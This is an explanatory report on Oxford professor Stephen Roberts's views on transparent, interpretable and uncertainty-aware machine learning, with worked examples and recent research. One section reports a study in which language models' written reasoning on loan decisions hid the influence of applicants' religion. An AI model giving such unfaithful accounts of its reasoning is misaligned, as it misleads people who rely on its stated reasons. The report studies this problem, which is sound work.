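# Stephen Roberts on explainable and transparent machine learning

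## Who Stephen Roberts is and where he has spoken about AI

Stephen Roberts is a professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford and a co-founder of Mind Foundry, a British company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer derives its rules from examples. Outside his research, Roberts publicly advocates AI that people can understand. He believes that people who rely on a machine learning system should be able to examine its data, its model and the inference that connects them, which are the three parts of a scheme called the AI Triangle. He also believes the system should report how uncertain its answers are. He has spoken, too, about what people must still do themselves when a machine advises them.

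### Career and commercial interest

Roberts has a first degree in physics and a doctorate in machine learning, and moved from Imperial College London to Oxford in 1999, according to his University of Oxford department profile, *Stephen Roberts*. He leads the university's Machine Learning Research Group. He specialises in noisy, sequential data, such as readings from a telescope or a financial market, and says he aims for methods that are "robust, reliable and uncertainty-aware". He also directs a programme on AI threat detection, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Stephen Roberts*.

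From 2015 to 2021 he directed the Oxford-Man Institute of Quantitative Finance, a research centre that applies mathematics and computing to financial markets. In 2018 his chair was named after Man Group, an investment firm. When eFinancialCareers (2018) interviewed him, he had 40 to 50 students, only half of whom specialised in finance.

Roberts and Michael Osborne, another Oxford professor, spun Mind Foundry out of the university in 2016, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* (2023). Oxford listed Roberts as "Co-Founder and Scientific Advisor" in December 2026, but Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team*, as of May 2026, lists him as "Co-founder and Chief Science Officer", a title he shares with Osborne. An adviser is usually less involved in a company's daily business than an officer, so the difference affects how far Roberts speaks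 for the firm.

Mind Foundry sells AI for high-stakes uses, where errors can seriously harm people or institutions. Insurance was one of its main markets. In 2022 it set up a laboratory in Oxford with the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa. The laboratory's projects included algorithms that detect signs of cognitive decline in drivers and a product that helps local governments inspect bridges. In December 2025 the insurer agreed to buy Mind Foundry's AI consulting division and move it into the laboratory, according to Insurance Edge's *Deals* (2025). Roberts sits on the laboratory's advisory board.

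By August 2026 Mind Foundry was presenting itself mainly as a supplier to the armed forces and security services. One of its products helps operators of acoustic sensors pick out the sound signatures of threats, and another combines data from many sensors into a single picture of a battlefield. The company advertises "First Principles Transparency" and models that "assess and relay their certainty" on its home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*. It also promises "explainable" insights in *Mind Foundry*, its entry with the defence trade body ADS.

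When Roberts argues for transparency, he is also arguing for something his own company sells. That doesn't make him wrong, since a researcher who had worked for years on noisy data might well found a company around the same convictions. But it is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, and to treat the company's descriptions of its products as advertising until someone outside has tested them.

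### How a learned model differs from a written program

In *Explaining the Origins of AI*, an interview on Mind Foundry's website, Roberts said that in classical programming people write the rules of the solution into the program, whereas in machine learning they write a procedure by which the computer works out the rules from examples. This difference helps explain why anyone would need to campaign for understandable software.

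An insurer that wants to catch fraudulent claims might have a programmer write a rule directly, such as sending an investigator any claim above £5,000 that a customer makes within 30 days of buying the policy. Anyone can read that rule, and the programmer can defend or change the two thresholds.

To get a rule by learning, the insurer starts from past claims, each with a note of whether it turned out to be fraud. These examples are the training data. The programmer then chooses a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, for instance:

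score = w₁ × (amount in thousands of pounds) + w₂ × (days since purchase) + b

The adjustable numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the parameters, which start at arbitrary values. The computer scores every past claim and measures how far each score is from the known outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for an honest claim). It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the total error, and repeats the process until the error stops falling. In general notation, training is a search for the parameters θ that minimize the sum of the errors between f(xᵢ; θ) and yᵢ, where xᵢ is the i-th example and yᵢ is its correct answer. The formula with its final parameters is the model, a mathematical rule learned from data that turns an input into a prediction or a decision.

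Suppose training ends with w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = −0.01 and b = 0.2. A £5,000 claim made ten days after purchase scores 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the same claim made after sixty days scores 0.1. A clerk can see why, because each day takes 0.01 off the score. No person chose these numbers, but the model is about as easy to read as the handwritten rule, so learning from data does not by itself make a model obscure.

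The difficulty comes with size and layering. In a neural network, the kind of model behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and similar systems, the computer feeds the results of many weighted sums into further weighted sums, with a non-linear step between one layer and the next. The effect of the claim's amount now depends on everything else in the input. A single parameter seldom stands for anything a clerk would recognise, and the largest networks have many billions of them. There is also no author to ask what a given value is for. A model whose route from input to output its users cannot follow is a black box. (A company can turn even the three-parameter formula into a black box for its customers, simply by keeping it secret.)

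The history Roberts gives in the interview includes two game-playing machines that fall on opposite sides of his distinction. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them largely by criteria that its engineers and chess advisers had written. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. Engineers could trace a Deep Blue move back to the search and the written criteria, but they had no such list of criteria for AlphaGo. Roberts places Deep Blue at the culmination of the first neural-network era, where it fits poorly because it is mostly a classical program in his sense of the term.

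Roberts told Mind Foundry that human input is "still an influential and integral part of the process" of learning. He describes training as learning a relationship between what an algorithm observes and what "the ideal answer" should look like, and somebody has to decide what counts as ideal. In the fraud example, the answers come from old case files. If investigators checked some kinds of customer more closely than others, they will have found more fraud among them, and the model will repeat that pattern. A user who could read every parameter would still miss this without knowing how the insurer had assembled the data.

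### "Maths, not magic"

Mind Foundry also asked Roberts what AI cannot do. He replied that it is not "a cure or a magic formula that solves every problem". He said that for everyone at the company "it is maths, not magic", and that it rests on scientific principles, "not on the hope that scale alone will solve a problem". Scale here means larger models, more data and more computing power.

One of the slogan's two claims, that AI is mathematics, is true and a useful corrective for a buyer who expects miracles. But a network with billions of parameters is also entirely mathematics, and it can still be a black box even though an engineer with access to it can inspect every multiplication. If Roberts wants people to be able to follow a model, he needs to add a requirement about what kind of mathematics it uses or what its makers disclose about it.

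Roberts's doubt about scale may be out of date. The interview is undated, but he mentions GPT-4 in it, so it took place no earlier than March 2023, when OpenAI released that model. Large general models have since improved a lot and now solve problems that GPT-4 could not.

Large general models can solve hard problems, and this is consistent with what Roberts said. He objected to relying on hope and on scale "alone", and the progress of large models does not by itself show how much of it came from scale and how much from better algorithms. When people can check an answer independently, as they can a mathematical proof, they need not understand how a model arrived at it. A sonar operator deciding whether a faint tone is a submarine has no such check, and so has reason to want to see how a model works and how sure it is, however capable the model may be.

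Roberts does not oppose scale. In an undated essay for Somerville College, where he is a fellow, he described machine learning "capable of intelligence at vast scale", drawing on billions of data streams, people and sensors. In the same passage, he wanted the results reduced to "interpretable quantitative summaries". The two texts are consistent if he welcomes scale as long as the system follows scientific principles and people can understand its output. He did not explain the hard part in the essay, which is how a system of that size would stay interpretable.

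He has a commercial interest in this question too. Mind Foundry recommends small models for tasks where data are scarce, so it competes for customers with firms that sell very large general models. Doubts about scale help its business about as much as demand for transparency does.

### The record, and what counts as his view

Roberts's public remarks are few and span about a decade. The earliest dated item is an eleven-minute podcast on how machines find patterns in scientific data, Oxford Podcasts' *'Artificial Intelligence' part 1* (2015). In autumn 2018 he discussed finance in the September interview with eFinancialCareers and in an hour-long conversation with two other guests and the philosopher Peter Millican, Oxford Podcasts' *Is the banking sector about to change for ever?* (2018). The Somerville essay has no date. The interviews for Mind Foundry include *Explaining the Origins of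 AI*, which accompanies a longer webinar of the same name. On 10 April 2024 he was one of four listed speakers at Oxford's Schmidt AI in Science Annual Lecture, on AI as the main driver of future science, according to Oxford Talks' *Prof. Stephen Roberts*. The latest item is a comment to Insurance Edge on the sale of the consulting division in December 2025. He said the insurance laboratory had laid a foundation for "algorithms of all levels of sophistication to work in harmony with society", which has little to do with transparency.

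This report treats words as Roberts's view only if a publication attributes them to him by name or prints them over his signature. That includes answers in a company interview, even though the company chose the questions and may have tidied the replies. It excludes podcast descriptions written by someone at Oxford, and lecture titles. Each remark is evidence only of what he thought about that subject at the time, so a 2018 remark about finance does not show what he thinks of the language models of 2026.

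The rule matters most for Mind Foundry's own articles, which cover the same subjects in much stronger language. *The Intelligent Application of Machine Learning in Defence*, an undated first-person piece not attributed to Roberts, dismisses foundation models (the very large general models behind products such as chatbots) as "brute force AI" and calls them "impossible to understand or explain". Roberts was more measured when he spoke to Mind Foundry under his own name. He called the recent advances "incredibly impressive" and listed large language models among the potentially revolutionary technologies now emerging, alongside uncertainty-aware AI and "transparent, interpretable AI". He warned that GPT-4's answers are so human-like that "we feel compelled to ascribe human-like agency to the algorithm", although it need be neither human nor conscious. He was cautioning users against mistaking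 fluency for a mind, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can ever explain such a model.

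## What transparency, interpretability and explainability mean to him

Roberts defined transparency, interpretability and explainability in *Explaining AI Explainability*, a short interview in which the company Mind Foundry asked how he teaches the terms to his students. The interview is undated, but its introduction mentions the recent talk about large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, so it probably comes from 2023 or later.

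### The AI Triangle

Roberts draws a triangle with the model, the data and the inference at its corners. A working system needs all three, and "if you take away one of them, it breaks". He doesn't define inference in the interview, but in machine learning the word usually means using a trained model to draw a conclusion from new data, which fits the diagram.

Roberts uses "transparency" to cover the entire triangle. Interpretability "has more to do with the model". An interpretable model "openly shows its internal workings", so people can trace how it reached a result, "at least at a kind of parametric level". Explainability is not one of the triangle's corners, because it "tends to deal with human understanding", and people differ in what they can understand. Mind Foundry concedes that other experts use the words differently, and some treat them as synonyms.

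A loan decision shows how the three can come apart. Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 3 − 5 × (share of income spent on debt) − 1.2 × (1 if the applicant moved house in the past year, otherwise 0)

and approves any score of 1 or more. An applicant who spends 30% of their income on debt scores 1.5 and gets the loan. If the same applicant has just moved house, the score is 0.3 and the lender refuses. A clerk can trace the refusal to a single number, so the model is interpretable. But the system is not transparent if the lender won't say which past loans the numbers came from. Nor is it explainable to an applicant who can't see what moving house has to do with repaying a debt.

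A second lender might publish its data, its code and all the parameters of a huge neural network, yet hardly anyone could trace a refusal through that network. It is unclear whether Roberts would call this transparent. The lender is transparent if transparency only means disclosure, but if people must also be able to follow what is disclosed, a transparent system has to be interpretable too. "Transparency across the entire space of the AI triangle" could mean either, and the difference matters to a company deciding what it has to publish.

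### The falling ball

Roberts uses the example of a model of a ball falling under gravity to distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability "lets us peer under the hood" at the rules, data and decision trees inside the model. Explainability is the "aha" moment when a person sees that a simple idea, the conservation of energy, accounts for all the detail. He contrasts this insight with looking at "a thousand values that describe the ball as it moves".

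He gives no figures, but they can be calculated. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from 5 metres takes about 1.01 seconds to land, so a table of a thousand values would give its position roughly once per millisecond. The ball falls 0.31 m in the first quarter of a second, 1.23 m in half a second and 4.91 m in one second. A person could read the whole table without seeing why the numbers are what they are.

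Conservation of energy replaces the table with one line. At height h, a ball of mass m has potential energy mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². By the time it reaches the ground, all of this has become kinetic energy, ½mv². Setting the two equal cancels the mass and gives

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 5) ≈ 9.9 m/s

Anyone who understands this can answer questions that the table doesn't cover. A ball dropped from 20 metres lands at twice the speed, and a heavier ball lands no faster.

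The trouble with the example is that conservation of energy explains the ball, and Roberts was supposed to be explaining the model. Suppose engineers trained the model on light balls falling through air. If air resistance grows with the square of the speed, a ball lands at

v = √(u² × (1 − e^(−2gh/u²)))

where u is the top speed it can reach in air. With u = 9 m/s, a 5-metre drop ends at about 7.5 m/s. A model that had learned this pattern would correctly predict 7.5, while a person who had just had the "aha" moment would expect 9.9. They would also be wrong to think that mass made no difference, since a heavier ball of the same size has a higher top speed.

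A model can make predictions that agree with a physical law without having learned the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Explaining the network's orbit predictions by saying it had learned the law of gravity would have been satisfying but false.

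The failure can be avoided. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, varied how many past positions a transformer could use. With only two, they could read the force on the planet almost exactly from the network's internal values (R² of about 0.999). With 100, they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit (about 0.998), and the network's long-range predictions were better. So two good predictors of the same orbits can need different explanations, and the more accurate one may not match the textbook explanation. However, this kind of test shows only that a network contains a quantity, not that the network uses it.

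### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without the other. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have no settled way to measure faithfulness because they can't observe a model's reasoning directly and their indirect tests may disagree.

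For example, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models approve or reject synthetic loan applications, using up to 2,500 applications to test each possible influence. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and checked whether the decision changed. They also read the reasoning that the model wrote with each decision.

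One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the applicant's religion flipped the decision, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one application and approved the other, with reasons that either applicant would have found sensible. The rejection cited the debt-to-income ratio, and the approval stated that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

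The effect is small, and the language model that Arcuschin and colleagues used to write the variations may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute. But when they tested their method by secretly instructing another model to favour certain applicants, the method detected 85% of the planted biases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

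A convincing explanation can make a wrong answer harder to spot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

This is awkward for a definition of explainability based on an "aha" moment. Roberts seems to want more than a feeling of satisfaction, since he describes the moment as one in which "the real meaning of something is grasped", and nobody can grasp that from a false explanation. But he also describes an insight that you can "almost feel in your stomach", and a false explanation can feel just the same. Telling a true explanation from a false one requires comparing it with the model's workings, which interpretability makes possible. A clerk with the three-number formula could see at once that "your debts are too high" was not why the lender refused the applicant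 who had moved house.

Although Roberts doesn't say so, his point that people differ also implies that a company advertising an "explainable" model should say who can understand the explanations and how it checked that they were true. An explanation based on conservation of energy doesn't help somebody who has never studied physics, and a loan applicant and a bank regulator may need different explanations of the same refusal.

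### The argument for transparency in high-stakes uses

The interview also contains an argument about high-stakes uses, but Mind Foundry makes it in the introduction. It does not appear in Roberts's answers. Set out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In some settings, such as legal decisions or decisions affecting millions of people, somebody must be able to explain the reasoning behind a decision.
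2. People can't explain the reasoning of a system that they can't follow.
3. LLMs are often black boxes, even to researchers.
4. So it is a problem to rely on LLMs for such decisions.
5. More generally, organisations that use AI responsibly must understand its capabilities, limitations and consequences.
6. They can't understand these without transparency.
7. So transparency must be the starting point for any AI system in the workplace.

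The demand for reasons has support from outside the company. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of 2025, wrote that opacity legally blocks the use of AI in some mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells very large models of the kind Mind Foundry competes with, so he had some reason to play the problem down. (He also hoped that Anthropic could profit from interpretability, so he was not disinterested.)

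The claim that nobody can understand a system's limitations without transparency is weaker. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing applications and comparing decisions, and they didn't need the training data or the parameters to do it. A bank can learn a great deal about a black box from this kind of testing.

It can't find an influence that nobody thought to test. In their experiment a language model proposed the candidates, and any factor it failed to propose went unexamined. With a short formula, an inspector can see every factor at once. This gives transparency an advantage where an unexpected failure would do great harm, as in lending or defence. But it doesn't support Mind Foundry's broader claim about "any AI solution deployed in the workplace", since an office can use a spam filter responsibly after checking only how often it goes wrong.

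Transparency in the sense of disclosure would also fail to meet the original demand, because a bank that published a billion parameters would still owe the applicant a reason. Its explanation would have to be both understandable and faithful to the model, so the argument supports interpretability and explainability more directly than it supports openness.

### How far researchers can explain large models

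When Mind Foundry asked whether most models are explainable, Roberts replied, "No, most are not." He said most models, "if they are interpretable at all", require people to think like a machine to understand what a neural network's weights mean, and admitted, "I certainly struggle with it". Since the interview is undated, his answer is best read as a judgement of the early years of the chatbot boom, not of the tools available in 2026.

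Those tools have improved considerably. By 2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a combination of artificial neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found only a small fraction of them.

Researchers have also traced how features act on one another. When they asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the crucial test, in which the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California one and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a false one would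 probably have predicted a change that didn't happen. However, explaining the answer to this one question took a great deal of human work.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) comes closer to the easy understanding that Roberts wanted. The method translates a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description. Another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate.

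The translations suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper, also reports that AI agents with the method did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

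But a readable translation is not necessarily a true explanation. Šekrst and Geld object that accurately rebuilding an activation from its description shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. A shelf number can likewise identify a book without describing its contents. The rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, and each translator covered a single layer of the network. Anthropic itself looks for support from other methods before it fully trusts a finding.

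Researchers in 2026 can give well-tested explanations of some things that large models do. They can't yet explain every decision a customer might ask about, and Roberts's answer still holds for LLMs. Amodei's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That would be a great achievement, but it would still not explain every decision.

### The Momentum Transformer

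Roberts has also helped to build a neural network for trading that is meant to make its predictions understandable. In *Trading with the Momentum Transformer*, Wood, Giegerich, Roberts and Stefan Zohren (2021) called the model "inherently interpretable".

Momentum traders buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. The model does this with 50 futures contracts, agreements to trade something, such as cocoa or a share index, at a later date. Each day it sets a position in each contract between −1, a full bet on a fall, and +1, a full bet on a rise. It was trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate.

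One of the two sets of weights a trader can inspect shows how much weight the model gives each input, as a share of 100%. In 2015–2020, the average weight was 30.8% for the latest daily return and 8.9% for the return over the past quarter. During the Covid crisis of 2020, the weight on the daily return fell to 24.4% and the weight on the quarterly return rose to 14.0%. A trader might conclude that the model was relying less on day-to-day movements and more on longer trends.

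The other set is the attention weights, which cover the days of the past year. The model computes a similarity score s between today, t, and each earlier day, τ, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(t, τ) = exp(s(t, τ)) / Σ exp(s(t, τ′))

where the sum runs over all the days τ′ in the window. It then blends information from those days in proportion to their weights. When the authors plotted the weights for the FTSE 100 share index before the 2008 crash, two days in rising markets had almost identical patterns. A day in a falling market had more weight on earlier falls. The weights also tended to peak at turning points in the market. In Roberts's terms, the weights offer interpretability, and "the model is treating today like last autumn's slump" would be the explanation that a trader takes from them.

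In historical tests over 1995–2020, the model outperformed an LSTM, an older type of network that processes the days in sequence, with an average Sharpe ratio of 2.54 against 1.70. These figures leave out trading costs, which the model was not trained to allow for. In 2015–2020, a cost of 0.025% cut its ratio from 1.71 to about zero. *Enhanced Momentum with Momentum Transformers* (Mason, Jagirdar and colleagues, 2024) later tested the design on company shares and reported an average ratio of 1.12 for 2020–2023, lower than the original result but well above the −0.18 of a conventional momentum strategy.

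The objection to calling the model interpretable is that attention weights may not show the reasons for its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify text. One network classified a film review as negative and gave a high weight to the word "waste", which looks like an obvious reason. They then found a very different set of weights, emphasising "was", that produced practically the same output. If both sets lead to the same result, a reader can't tell from either which word was responsible. Attention weights did better in their tests of simpler networks. Other researchers replied that such weights can still be plausible explanations, depending on what one expects an explanation to do.

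More recent work on forecasting, which is closer to Roberts's field, has given mixed results. In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) trained a model to predict hourly electricity demand in Panama. Over 31 days, its median error for the time of peak demand was zero hours, but the hour with the most attention was a median of five hours from the true peak and never matched it. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a different forecasting model, reports that the attention weights passed a direct test of faithfulness. The test measured how much the predictions worsened when the three variables with the most attention were removed, and separately when the three with the least were removed.

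The Momentum Transformer's own results give some reason for caution. Wood and colleagues also built a version with four extra inputs that signal sudden changes in the market. During the Covid crisis each of the four had a below-average weight, yet the model's Sharpe ratio was 2.47 with them and 1.22 without them. They suggest that the signals mattered more during the crash than after a new trend had set in, which would make an average weight misleading. To check whether the attention weights were reasons, a trader could run the *CVTA* test on this model by removing the turning points with the most weight and seeing whether its positions changed.

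## Why a model should say how uncertain it is

An explanation of a trading model is of little use if the pattern it explains arose by chance. Roberts discussed this problem in *Honesty is key to machine learning's future*, an interview with Risk.net, a news site about financial risk. It appeared in February 2019, judging by its place in the site's *Machine learning* listing. He compared investors who see patterns that aren't in the data to ancient astrologers who saw lions, bears and deities in the stars. He said algorithms are even more capable than people of finding "weird and wonderful things" in the numbers.

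Risk.net's editors used the phrase "tomorrow's models will gracefully admit defeat" in the interview's subtitle, and Roberts had made a similar point to MoneyWeek. In *Meet the machine that can see the future*, an undated interview from 2014 or later, Frankl-Duval asked him how his forecasting system would cope with conditions it had not encountered before. Roberts replied that nobody could know, but that it was still valuable for a system to "say something unusual is happening", even if it could not forecast where markets would go next.

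### False patterns

The fault Roberts described to Risk.net is overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in past data that do not recur in new data. Suppose a computer tests 1,024 worthless trading rules on whether a share price rose or fell in each of ten months. Each rule is no better than a coin toss, so its chance of getting all ten months right is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On average, one rule will have a perfect record, but it will still have only a one-in-two chance of being right in the eleventh month. A person might try a dozen rules in an afternoon, but a computer can try millions, so it is far more likely to find rules that fit the past by chance.

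A flexible model can make the same mistake without listing any rules. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten data points, fitting their noise as well. The risk is greatest when data are scarce. In *Arnott, Harvey*, a Risk.net report from January 2019, the investor Rob Arnott compared training powerful algorithms on sparse data to driving a Ferrari on a dirt track.

Roberts told eFinancialCareers in 2018 that in finance "the rules change from move to move" and "you never have full 'observability'". In Go, the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, so lessons from old games still apply. A longer history of market prices may only add data from periods when the market followed different rules.

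Roberts applied the point to engineering as well as finance. The Royal Academy of Engineering and Man Group appointed him to a five-year research chair, which he held by October 2018. At the time of the appointment, he told The Hedge Fund Journal that hard engineering problems are "rarely black and white". He said the key was to "develop ways to manage uncertainty" and a process that could change over time.

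### Bayesian prediction

Uncertainty quantification means attaching to each prediction a measure of how far it may be wrong. An average score can't do this. Frankl-Duval reported that Roberts's system correctly predicted the direction of a US employment figure 94% of the time, but an investor can't tell from that rate which forecasts belong to the other 6%. Roberts said it would be "even more valuable" than predicting direction, though much harder, to forecast the size of a movement or a limit on it.

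One way to get such a measure is Bayesian statistics, which Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists among the methods of his research. Ordinary training, as in the insurance example, ends with one value for each parameter. A Bayesian model keeps every plausible set of values and gives each a probability. It then predicts by averaging over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

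Here D is the training data, x is a new input, y is the outcome to predict and w is a possible set of parameters. The term p(y | x, w) is the prediction that one set of parameters would make. The term p(w | D) is the probability of that set given the data, which is proportional to p(D | w) × p(w). A set of parameters therefore gains weight if it fits the data well and if it was plausible to begin with, as measured by the prior, p(w).

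The trading rule with the perfect record shows what the averaging does. Suppose an analyst believes beforehand that one rule in 10,000 always works and that the rest are coin tosses. After ten correct calls, the probability that this rule works is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.09

The rule's chance of being right next month is therefore 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.5, or about 55%. Someone who simply picked the rule with the best record might have expected 100%. The Bayesian calculation removes most of this false confidence, though it doesn't find a better rule.

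Large neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to compute the integral exactly, so researchers approximate it. One approach is to train several networks and see where they disagree. The University of Manchester's *Building safer AI for cars and medical devices* (2025) describes how researchers there use a set of networks to produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. They intend the method for systems such as insulin pumps, where a doctor needs to know when a blood-sugar prediction might be wrong.

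### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

The Manchester method also separates cases in which more data could improve a prediction from cases in which the uncertainty will remain. A made-up example, not from Roberts, shows why this matters. An engineer wants to know how likely a structure of a certain design is to be sound. Inspectors have checked 10 structures of one design and found 8 sound. They have checked 1,000 structures of another design and found 800 sound.

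The success rate is 80% in both cases. If the engineer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after s sound structures out of n the estimated rate is

m = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

and its standard deviation, a measure of how far the true rate may lie from the estimate, is

√(m(1 − m) / (n + 3))

For 8 out of 10, the estimate is 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. For 800 out of 1,000, it is 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.013.

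Suppose the engineer refers a design to a human expert whenever the estimate minus two standard deviations falls below 0.7. The design with 10 records comes out at 0.51 and goes to the expert, while the one with 1,000 records comes out at 0.77 and passes. At the same success rate, about 75 records would have been enough to pass.

But even with 1,000 records, about one structure in five is unsound, and the engineer still can't tell which. The variance of the outcome for the next structure (counting sound as 1 and unsound as 0) splits into two parts:

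total variance = average noise + variance due to not knowing the rate

With 10 records this is 0.1875 = 0.1731 + 0.0144, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1604 = 0.1602 + 0.0002. The extra 990 inspections almost eliminated the uncertainty about the rate (the second term) but reduced the noise (the first term) only slightly. To reduce the noise further, the engineer would have to measure something new about each structure, such as the depth of its cracks. A cut-off of 0.7 would be dangerously low for a real bridge. The calculation shows how well the engineer knows the risk, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

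### How uncertainty relates to explanation

A measure of uncertainty shows when to doubt a prediction but not why the model made it. If a lender's model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, give or take 25 points, a clerk knows to be careful, but not whether the range is wide because the lender has seen few similar applicants or because the applicant's income is irregular. Splitting the uncertainty into its two parts helps a little, since it shows whether more records would narrow the range.

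An explanation may not show how uncertain a model is. The language models that cited an applicant's debts when religion had influenced their answers included no sign of uncertainty in their explanations. A measure of uncertainty would not necessarily have revealed the influence of religion, because a model trained on thousands of biased decisions can reproduce the bias with a very narrow range of uncertainty. People need both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty.

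The link between uncertainty and explainability is an inference from Roberts's statements. He did not mention uncertainty when he defined explainability for Mind Foundry. In the Somerville essay, he looked forward to new "probabilistic reasoning architectures" and to interpretable summaries of data, but he did not connect the two. The AI Triangle allows for such a link, because if transparency covers inference, it could reasonably include how strongly the data support a conclusion.

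Roberts's colleague Davide Zilli was client services director at Mind Foundry, which described its algorithms as "humble and honest". Zilli (2020) wrote that probabilistic methods typically work in a more "honest" and transparent way than deep neural networks, and wanted software to evaluate a model's certainty and alert users when the model needed retraining.

Zilli's comparison is too simple. A set of neural networks can give a range of outcomes and still be a black box, with more parameters to follow than a single network. The three-parameter insurance formula is easy to read but doesn't show how uncertain its score is. Probabilistic methods do show how much uncertainty the data leave, which most models don't.

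### When the assumptions are wrong

A calculated range is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. In the trading example, an analyst who believed beforehand that one rule in 100 worked, instead of one in 10,000, would use the same data to put the chance of another correct call at 96% instead of 55%. The prior belief usually matters less as data accumulate, but markets that keep changing may never produce enough relevant data to show which belief is right.

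Roberts pointed out another trap to Frankl-Duval. Sources that seem independent may have "hidden levels of correlation" because some common factor moves them all. Suppose a system averages 100 forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 point. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, it is

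10 × √(0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 3.3 points

A system that assumed independence would report less than a third of the true uncertainty. Roberts said his group could now build such correlations into the model, along with "extra levels of uncertainty", although it remained to be seen whether this would help in finance.

A change in conditions is harder to deal with. If the 1,000 structures were all inland and the engineer applies the result to a salty coast where only half the structures are sound, the calculation will still give 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so every coastal structure will pass. The range should be wider for the coast, but it stays narrow because the formula doesn't account for salt.

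Engineers have partial remedies. In conformal prediction, they set aside some past cases and widen the predicted ranges until they cover, say, 90% of the true outcomes. This works without a correct prior, but it also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Engineers can add a separate check that flags unfamiliar inputs, which is close to what Roberts proposed for markets. The Manchester researchers also want their method to stay reliable when conditions shift, but the university's announcement gives no test results. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know". Their publisher, the Georgetown University research centre CSET, presents this as an open research problem.

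Roberts acknowledged this limit when he told Frankl-Duval that "in a period of extreme abnormality" there was no way to forecast the future of a financial system from current events, and that at best a system could point to similar past periods as clues. A range that sometimes fails is still more useful than a prediction without one, provided users know which changes it doesn't account for. If they take it as a guarantee, it may do more harm than having no range.

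### Uncertainty that doesn't fit a number

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Beyond Quantification*. They accept that a doctor can sensibly put the probability of a bacterial infection at 70%. But when a patient keeps returning with vague complaints that might point to domestic abuse, the doctor also has to decide whether to ask directly and what to write in the file. More data would not settle this, because reasonable people can interpret the same situation differently and the doctor's ethical standards are still developing. The paper calls this hermeneutic uncertainty, as opposed to a gap in knowledge.

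They worry that a system that reports only percentages will draw attention away from these questions and that professionals will gradually lose the ability to notice them. They would rather have a system use language that doctors, ethicists and patient advocates had worked out together to suggest that the doctor allow more time for the patient's story. Their paper offers no experiment showing that percentages have this effect.

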